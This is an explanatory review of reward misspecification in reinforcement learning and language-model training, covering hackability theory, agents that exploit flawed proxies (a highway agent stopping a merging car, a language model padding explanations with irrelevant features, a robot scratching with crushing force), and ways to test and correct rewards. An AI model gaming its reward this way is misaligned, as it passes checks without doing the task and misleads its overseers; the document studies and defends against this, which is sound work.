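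In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because if the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1. But a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. So leaving something out of a proxy is not always harmful.

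Small changes in the owner's preferences can make a proxy exploitable, though. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room cleaned, but the true values of the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth 2. The robot can't raise the proxy return and lower the true return by changing which rooms it cleans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot can do both by cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, instead of the kitchen.

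Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. Take three policies with these invented returns:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house | 10 | 10 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 6 | 3 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the three policies in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable within this set. A fourth policy cleans the whole house with probability 0.45 and otherwise leaves the robot on its charger. Its expected return is 4.5 under both rewards. Switching from the kitchen policy to this one raises the proxy return from 3 to 4.5 and lowers the true return from 6 to 4.5.

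Any probability between 0.3 and 0.6 has the same effect. The gap closes only if the proxy also gives 6 for cleaning the kitchen. The same must be true of every other policy, so the proxy must match the true reward everywhere, except for a change of scale or an added constant.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for the set of all *stationary* policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. (The policy of the robot above is not stationary, because the robot has to remember its random choice, but a longer argument leads to the same conclusion.) The result also holds when the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random.

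The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that both rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the designer's wishes must be expressible in that form.

Finite sets of policies, such as all those that never act at random, are an exception. They always have a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking. A later summary of the work, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, suggests this may not help much in practice, since the proxy can be a slightly altered version of the true reward.

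Potential-based shaping passes the test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Few other rewards in use would pass. A success check that ignores broken crockery is hackable if the owner cares about crockery, and a weighted sum with slightly wrong weights is hackable too.

The definition is very strict, however, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training would never make that change. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. This policy would have a high true return and a low proxy return, so it would make the proxy hackable, but training is unlikely to find it and then abandon it for the dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different definition and calls this one "clearly too restrictive". The theorem is a good reason not to expect a reward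 that is safe by construction, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran experiments in four simulated environments, in which an agent controls cars in highway traffic, sets social distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments, trained agents of different sizes on each, and scored the agents with a separate true reward.

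They sorted the flaws into three kinds. The last column counts the proxies for which the true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew:

| Kind of flaw | Example | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
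| Scope: a quantity measured over too small an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

In these nine proxies, choosing the wrong quantity seems to have done harm more often than choosing the wrong weight, though nine are too few for a firm conclusion. If this holds generally, tuning the weights is a smaller part of the problem than choosing which quantities to reward.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to let the car on the ramp merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the other cars never had to slow down.

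An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earns a higher reward. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 cars travel at 28 m/s. If it stops, the other twenty travel at 30 m/s and the average is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6 m/s, which is higher even though the stopped car never reaches its destination. An engineer who tested this reward with a small network would have had no reason to distrust it.

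Action precision and training length mattered as well as network size. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. On Riverraid, one proxy that had been harmless in larger networks became harmful in longer training runs, after a period in which both rewards rose together.

The proxies were also plausible. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 attempts per policy, and it was negative in only one case, the highway ramp environment with average speed as the proxy. In most cases it was strongly positive, yet agents still gamed some of those proxies. The correlation describes only the sampled behaviour, and training can lead to behaviour far outside that sample.

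These results show that gaming can appear without warning as agents improve, but five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues built the flaws in deliberately. The insulin task, one of the five, is also a debatable case. Its proxy was the patient's medical risk, and its true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but raised the total cost by using more insulin, a trade-off many patients would consider an improvement.

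### Measuring the damage exactly

Pan and colleagues had to choose what counted as the true reward, and studies of language models usually rely on a larger test suite or a stronger judge to measure it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute the quality of an answer exactly.

A language model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the type of login and the destination of the data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine the decision. For example, if the rules block every intern who sends passwords to a public website, then the role, the passwords and the destination determine the decision, and earlier violations are irrelevant.

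The score combines two fractions. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that are relevant, and recall $R$ is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score also deducts points for long explanations and for naming the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, some on this exact score and others on a degraded version of it. They then used the exact score to evaluate every final model on 96 new cases. Before training, the model scored 0.731. Where the table shows two numbers, they come from two runs.

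| Reward during training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| The checker's copy of the rules lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| The checker treats related features as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% random error for each feature | 0.821 |
| 15% random error for each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% random error for each feature | 0.641 |
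| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

The models in the last two rows learned to game their rewards by padding their explanations with irrelevant features. If three features determine a decision, those three plus five irrelevant ones also determine it, so citing more features never lowers either reward. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its exact score was 0.55, but its sufficiency reward was a perfect 1.00.

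In the first sufficiency run, the final model scored 0.940 under the reward it was trained on and 0.667 under the exact one. The average number of cited features rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Models trained on the exact score ended with about four. The padded explanations did not become longer, so a limit on length would not have caught them.

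Rewarding only the correct decision failed for another reason. Almost every explanation already named the right decision, so all explanations in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

The paper's title singles out "optimistic" rewards, which score explanations too highly on average. But in these runs, random errors at a rate of 15% did about as much damage as the sufficiency reward. With ten features, errors at that rate affect about 80% of explanations. The case against optimistic rewards is stronger once Arunkumar and colleagues adjust for how often each reward ranks a worse explanation above a better one, and for how many steps taught the model anything. They then estimate that optimistic errors did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

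Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment in different software, varying the model and other settings. The sufficiency reward lowered the exact score in all ten comparisons, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Random errors also lowered the score less than before, by at most about 0.07. Several explanations for the smaller effect failed when tested. The results therefore establish fairly well that the sufficiency reward lowers the exact score, but not by how much.

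Human-designed formulas produced the padding, while the language-model judge caused no measurable harm. This is only weak evidence for model judges, because there was only one such run, and the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, with a fixed formula handling the rest.

Even an exact score can hide gaming. Arunkumar and colleagues tested six models on real access policies that none had seen in training. The model trained to pad its explanations had the highest average $F_1$, at 0.779, because it cited nearly everything and $F_1$ rewards high recall. Its precision was about as low as any model's. The differences in $F_1$ were within the noise, but the averages alone would not have revealed the padding.

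### Walking backwards and scratching too hard

In robotics, the usual measure of success is a benchmark score, which is also written by people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mainly compares methods by these scores, but two of its authors also watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did so as they expected).

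This is a very small study. Both raters knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. On the few clips both rated, they agreed well about completion (correlation 0.83, 24 clips) and less well about naturalness (0.54, 17 clips).

The clearest result concerns a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but with all nine the humanoid flailed its way forward, and raters judged the movement unnatural.

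Reinforcement learning often finds odd ways to move, so the researchers checked whether the learning algorithm was at fault by scripting two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the fault was in the reward. *HumanoidBench* (2024), which supplies the two tasks, describes walking as keeping a speed close to 1 m/s in a fixed direction without falling. Its reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort. Hopping backwards at the right speed can satisfy that description, and rocking presumably earns reward on each forward swing.

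A robot that moves at 1 m/s without falling has arguably done what the task description asked, and naturalness is an extra expectation. People disagree about naturalness, but there was little disagreement here, as raters gave the humanoid the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings.

In another case, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's arm. Its policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

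People had written all these reference rewards, and on the humanoid and care tasks the supervised search methods used them to choose between model-written candidates. If a reference reward counts hopping backwards as walking, the search can select a candidate that teaches hopping, and the model-written reward then has the same gap that a person left in the reference.

Replacing the reference reward with a model that watches videos avoids this gap, but contact force is hard to see on video, even for people. On the care tasks, the raters' completion scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark's, compared with 0.78 on simpler arm tasks. The judge model did worst on high-scoring clips, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of that difference may come from errors in the benchmark,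 since a judge that correctly rejects a backward hop also disagrees with the benchmark score.

The researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as automated methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. This is a guess, but it fits what Pan and colleagues found with larger networks.

### Requirements that nobody wrote into the reward

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the robot in the scratching task should press with 3 N while moving at 0.1 m/s. The policy exceeded that force a thousandfold and still scored well, probably because the excess was brief. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps and the reward is summed over them, so ten steps of crushing force could lose only about 1% of the reward, however badly they hurt the patient.

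Hinckeldey and colleagues also wrote a separate reward for the patient's preferences, which covers the range of acceptable force, the speed and repeated contact. The scratching policy scored poorly on it. The software therefore included these preferences, but the function that the benchmark used as its reference did not.

Including the preference reward would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Its three preferences share a fixed budget of 40% to 50% of the highest possible reward per step. That suits a patient who likes a lighter touch, but no amount of good scratching should make up for breaking a limit that prevents injury.

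How easily a designer can express such a limit depends on the kind of reward. In a hand-engineered reward, it would normally be a penalty term. Suppose the reward adds 1 for each step of scratching and subtracts 5 for each step above 50 N. If the robot can reach the itch 60 steps sooner by shoving the arm aside for ten steps, it gains 60 and loses 50, so training favours the shove. The engineer has to know the limit and choose a penalty weight large enough that exceeding the limit never increases the total reward.

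A hard-coded check can make the limit absolute by counting an attempt as a success only if the force never exceeded 50 N. The designer doesn't need to choose a weight, and a shove earns no reward. But an untrained robot will succeed even less often, so the reward becomes sparser. The designer also still has to think of the force condition, because a check that tests only whether the tool reached the itch would count an attempt as a success even if the robot broke an arm.

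With an AI-generated reward, both the language model and the person who writes the task description could recognise the need for a force penalty. The model was probably trained on more text about robot safety than most people who write rewards have read, and it could add the penalty without being told. The person could also ask for one in the description. DrEureka, a version of Eureka for real robots, adds an instruction to the prompt asking for stable, smooth motion.

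A limit, such as one on force, has to be in the task metric or the judge's instructions as well as in the prompt. A reward that limits force may train a slower policy, and if the metric ignores force, the search will discard that reward and keep one that trains a rougher policy. The equivalent in a rubric is a criterion with a heavy penalty, which model-written rubrics often lack.

Engineers who build robots to work beside people put force limits in the robot's control system rather than in a reward function. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 requires that an unintended contact cause no stress beyond the onset of pain, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), explains how to apply such limits. The engineer works out which contacts could happen,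 looks up the limits for each part of the body, and builds monitoring of force, speed and position into the control system. The engineer then measures the contact force and pressure with a sensor mounted on a spring.

Only limits on force or speed that are official safety functions count during these measurements, so a robot that is gentle only because its reward penalised force would get no credit for it. This seems right, since a monitored limit still applies in situations that were not part of training, where a trained policy can behave differently.

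The guidance covers only industrial robots and excludes household, service and medical ones. Under it, designers should also rule out contact with the head wherever possible, which a robot that brushes teeth cannot do. Somebody who knows the patients would have to decide how much force is acceptable for a care robot.

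## Checking and correcting a reward before it is trusted

A robot's control system can enforce a force limit that its reward omits, but most faults in a reward have no similar safeguard. Designers can catch some of them before training, when they are still easy to correct. For a hand-engineered sum of reward terms, the arithmetic that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards is a good first step. Success checks and model-written code need other tests, and some faults appear only after a policy starts learning.

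### Attacking a checker with wrong answers

In fuzz testing, engineers feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to find the ones it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies this to checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests that a language model sends to another program). In outline, the procedure is:

1. Write tasks with known answers.
2. Generate answers with typical defects, such as a contradictory result or a program that prints the expected output instead of returning it.
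3. Run both the checker and a stricter version of it on every answer.
4. Inspect each answer that the checker accepts and the stricter version rejects.
5. Fix the checker and repeat with new variations.

The experiment used checkers with planted bugs. For example, the mathematics checker took the first number in the text as the answer. The table shows how the share of wrong answers each checker accepted fell as the author added fixes one by one.

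| Checker | At first | After each fix, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%; reject contradictions: 23%; tighten the numerical tolerance: 0% |
| Code | 55% | Require a returned value: 26%; add hidden tests: 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%; check the values: 37%; reject extra fields: 25%; reject duplicate fields: 12%; reject surrounding text: 0% |

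The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the same person chose the bugs, the wrong answers and the fixes. Still, checking the values in a tool call removed more false positives than any other fix to that checker, so a designer with little time could start there.

Existing software gave more mixed results. The open-source checker math-verify accepted ten of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number in a sentence but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task requires a marked answer. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers. These were simple sums, however, and Huang and colleagues found that strict rules reject many correct answers to harder problems. A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so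 this result does not show that it would reject a call it could parse but that had the wrong values.

The author also simulated training with a program that repeatedly favoured whichever answer templates earned reward. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward rose to 0.97 while only 15% of the answers were correct. A language model might take longer to find the bugs, because the program's fixed pool of templates already contained many answers that exploited them.

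Fuzz testing suits hard-coded checks, including unit tests that a model wrote. It is harder to apply to a weighted sum, which doesn't give a pass or fail result that a stricter version could contradict. It also finds only the kinds of bug that somebody thought to look for. For example, a policy found a weakness in one of Huang's checking models by submitting a single "{", which a designer would have missed without trying that input.

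### Ranking successes above failures

A designer can test a dense reward on recorded attempts, without training a new policy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built this test into CARD, one of the systems that revise Eureka's loop. A reward passes if every successful attempt earns more per step than every failed one:

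$$\min_{\tau\,\in\,\text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in attempt $\tau$. In practice, CARD accepts a reward when the ordering is at least 80% accurate. If a revised reward falls below this threshold, the system skips training and shows the language model the accuracy and two example attempts. On a door-unlocking task, the language model added a large bonus for success after this kind of feedback, and the policy's success rate then rose sharply.

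Sun and colleagues divide an episode's total reward by its number of steps because many episodes end on success, so failures last longer and can accumulate more reward. But training maximises the total, not the average. Suppose a success takes 50 steps at 1 point each, and a failure lasts 200 steps at 0.6 points each. The success has the higher average, so the reward passes CARD's test. Yet the failure earns 120 points in total and the success only 50, and the failure still earns more after discounting at 0.99. A designer should therefore compare the totals as well, since a reward that passes the test can still favour stalling.

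The test also needs both successes and failures, so CARD has to train on its first reward before it can test anything. Because the recorded attempts come from earlier policies, the test may miss a trick that a new reward encourages but none of those policies used.

CARD's rewards roughly matched or beat the experts' on ten of 12 simulated manipulation tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, mostly because it made three requests to the model instead of 96. Sun and colleagues tried removing the ranking test's feedback on three tasks, and results got worse on all three.

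### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Success and failure make a coarse ranking. A person may also prefer one failure to another, or a smooth success to a rough one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a reward agrees with such preferences. A person compares pairs of attempts, and the designer computes the return of each attempt under the reward. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

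$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues used, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

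Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car:

| Outcome | Return | Rank under the reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four outcomes form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as the person does, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the sixth pair, the reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, even though the gamble means a crash in every ten trips. If the person had ranked only the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would have been a perfect 1, and the designer would not have noticed this problem. The reward would rank staying parked above the gamble only if the return for a crash were below −90.

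The choice of attempts therefore matters a great deal. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, which they obtained from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water grid, scores from twelve attempts closely tracked those from 1,200.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Adding potential-based shaping does not change it either, provided that the attempts share the same starting conditions and the task has no time limit. This is useful because neither change affects the behavior the reward specifies. But both can affect learning, so the coefficient does not measure how easily a policy can learn from the reward.

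For this reason, the coefficient suits dense rewards better than success checks. Suppose a check gives the car 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. Parking and crashing now tie, so $P = 4$, $Q = 1$ and $X_0 = 1$, and the coefficient falls to 3/√30, or about 0.55. Part of that drop reflects a real limitation, but a check that ignores differences between failures may still be the right reward for the task.

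Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps designers. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water grid. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking behind it came from the same task metric that decided which policies were better.

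*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 other practitioners, split into two groups, tuned all eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander. A person had already watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each pair. Both groups could see the return their weights gave each clip, but only one group also saw the coefficient. Landers trained with that group's rewards reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group.

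The control group had only five people, and its average of 20% had a standard error of 20 points. One perfect reward and four complete failures would give exactly those figures, so replacing one participant could have changed the result a lot. Participants who saw the coefficient reported about 30% less mental workload but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the control group.

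The same paper therefore automates the tuning. It replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so an algorithm can learn a reward directly from the comparisons. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, the learned rewards did as well as or better than those from the standard method.

### Comparing rewards partway through training

None of these tests shows which of several plausible rewards will teach a policy best. A short training run can, but the result may depend on when in training the designer does it. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards by copying a partly trained policy, training each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and scoring all the copies with the same task metric. Because the copies started out identical, differences in earlier luck or experience could not affect the comparison.

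They tested three hand-crafted rewards for the cabinet-opening task. A comparison counted as informative if the same reward won in at least three quarters of repeated trials and its lead was clearly above zero. The table shows the winner of each informative comparison, with a dash for the rest:

| Policy's training so far | 50 more updates | 100 more | 200 more | 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 updates | – | – | – | – |
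| 1,000 updates | – | – | Reward A | Reward A |
| 1,500 updates | Reward B | Reward B | – | Reward A |
| 2,000 updates | – | – | – | – |

Early comparisons were uninformative, probably because a weak policy rarely reaches the situations where the rewards differ. Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the policy is competent enough. Their results do not fully fit this conclusion, since no comparison counted as informative after 2,000 updates. After 1,500 updates, all three comparisons did, but reward B ranked higher in two short tests and reward A in the longest. So even a reward that wins consistently may only be the one that helps most over the next few updates.

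Quick trials of generated rewards, such as those Wang and colleagues used to choose among three candidates, call for caution. In these trials, a reward that guides a beginner well can beat one that would teach the finished skill better.

Wu and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of a dense reward and one closer to the task by starting with the first and switching early to the second. Averaged over eight runs, the final success score was 0.163, compared with 0.022 for training on the second reward throughout. The peak score was also higher, at 0.389 compared with 0.215, but the runs varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Extending the training on the second reward alone by the amount of training used for the comparisons raised its peak score to 0.339, but its final score stayed near zero.

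When a language model wrote the rewards, the same schedule raised the peak from 0.21 to 0.64 in one set of candidates but only from 0.15 to 0.21 in another.

The method works for dense rewards from any author. It needs a trustworthy task metric and a policy that succeeds at least sometimes. On a cube-stacking task, every method failed, so there was nothing to rank. The method is also compute-intensive, since one pass through the last column of the table takes 4 × 3 × 400 = 4,800 updates, more than twice as many as it took to reach the final checkpoint.

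### Treating the written reward as evidence

Checks before and during training still miss situations that the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and rely on that evidence only in the kinds of environment the designer had in mind.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ the environment they were written for. The vector $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot encounters on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. If the true weights are $w$, the true value of that behaviour is $w^\top\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to valuable behaviour in $\tilde M$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible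 set of true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

In an invented example of the update, a robot has to cross a field. The direct path takes six steps, three of them on grass, and a dirt path takes eight. The robot loses 1 point for each step, and the designer adds a penalty of 2 more points for each step on grass. The robot therefore takes the dirt path, losing 8 points instead of 12. Without the penalty, it would have gone straight across.

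The written penalty can be used to estimate the probability that the designer minds the grass. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the designer's only alternative was to write no penalty. If the designer minds the grass, the true values of the two paths are −8 and −12, and the chance of writing the penalty is $e^{-8}/(e^{-8}+e^{-12})$, or 98%. If the designer does not mind, the values are −8 and −6, and the chance is 12%. Starting from even odds, the probability that the designer minds the grass rises to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or 89%.

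Now suppose the robot later meets lava, which was not in the original field. The robot would have taken zero steps on lava there whatever reward the designer had written, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the update. If the robot considered weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely before the update, it still considers them equally likely afterward.

The direct route now takes eight steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes 12:

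| Assumption about lava | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, with no lava penalty | −8 | −12 | Direct route |
| Average of the three weights | −8 | −12 | Direct route |
| Worst of the three weights | −28 | −12 | Detour |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still enter the lava if it plans for the average reward, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of likely reward weights.

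In simulated grid worlds, this robot reliably avoided lava that its designer had forgotten to account for, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The same caution that keeps the robot away from lava would also keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer instead. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, and it requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards. These requirements can be met in a small grid but not in most robotics tasks.

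Hand-engineered sums suit the method best, but its main assumption also fits rewards from a search like Eureka's, which keeps a reward because it worked well in one simulator. Such a reward is evidence about the task metric used in the search, so if that metric is wrong, the method will infer the wrong metric rather than what the designer wanted. For both kinds of reward, recording which environments the reward was written for takes little effort and would help the next person who reuses it.

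### Starting from a person's reward or comments

A designer can also correct a reward by combining human and AI sources. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and Eureka alone, even on tasks where the human reward was worse than Eureka's.

A poor starting reward may not always help a search. In Urgun and Gungor's kitchen experiments, one search that started from a faulty built-in reward ended with a result well below that of the corrected hand-written reward. A designer who supplies a starting reward should probably also let part of the search start from scratch.

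People can also supply comments instead of code. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the project two videos in random order, one of the resulting policy and one of the policy from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by human comments, which ran somewhat more slowly but looked safer and more stable.

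The task metric was speed, so an automatic search would have rejected the policy that most people preferred. This result comes from one task and one pair of policies, and viewers may judge a gait differently from engineers who have to use the robot. But it shows that comments can add a requirement the metric lacks.

### Safety instructions for a real robot

Stability in simulation matters more when the policy has to run on a physical robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write rewards for a small four-legged robot that had to run at 2 m/s. One prompt stated only the speed, while the other also asked for steady motion, smooth leg movements that avoid the joint limits, and a level torso about 0.34 m above the ground.

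| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Speed and safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Without the instructions, the simulated robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. Neither policy had trained with randomised physics, a common way to prepare policies for the real world, so randomisation cannot explain the difference.

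The search scored policies by $\exp(-(v-2)^2/0.25)$, where $v$ is the speed. At the average speeds in the table, this gives 0.89 to the policy that could not walk and 0.70 to the one that could, so a designer who compared the two in simulation would have picked the wrong one. The instructions still worked because every candidate in that search came from a prompt with safety requirements, which left fewer reckless rewards to choose from.

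The rewards also differed in structure: the speed-only prompt produced a sum of a speed term and two small penalties for jerky or rotating motion, while the longer prompt produced a product of five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The height term is $\exp(-5\,|h - 0.34|)$, so running with the torso 10 cm too low cuts the whole reward by 39% at any speed. Exceeding a joint limit reduces the reward for that step to zero.

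A person had supplied the torso height and listed the qualities that mattered, and GPT-4 turned them into code. This suggests that GPT-4 was good at combining requirements a person had already identified, but the experiment does not show whether a vague request for safe behaviour would have worked as well.

### Who should write which part

These experiments suggest dividing the work between a person, hard-coded checks and a language model. The person should state the outcome, the limits and the environments where the skill must work, because a mistake in any of these will carry through every later step. The person should also rank some example attempts, including risky ones. Where a program can measure the outcome or a limit, hard-coding that part as a check is better than relying on the weights. A language model can then propose guiding terms and weights, since a trustworthy check or metric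 can reject the bad ones.

Models can also write tests, and they are good at producing many unusual cases. But a model that writes both the reward and its test may make the same mistake in both. In the cube example from the start, model-written code treated a count of steps as a number of seconds. If the model misreads the simulator in the same way when it writes the test, the test will also accept a hold of two steps as two seconds.

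Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of generated rewards have a serious fault and a test misses one fault in ten. If the errors are independent, 2% of the rewards are both faulty and approved. If half of the faults come from a misreading that is also built into the test, the test misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and the figure rises to 11%.

Fuzz testing has the same weakness when it relies on a stricter checker, because it flags only answers the two checkers disagree on. Using a different model for the test should help, as in RubricArmor, where separate models attack a rubric and confirm the defects. But two models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, and both will repeat a mistake in the task description.

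Cases that a person has labelled are a more independent check. If a shared mistake affects one situation in ten, 30 randomly chosen cases have a 96% chance of including at least one example. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 26%, so the person should also deliberately pick unusual cases, such as a cube resting on the robot's forearm.
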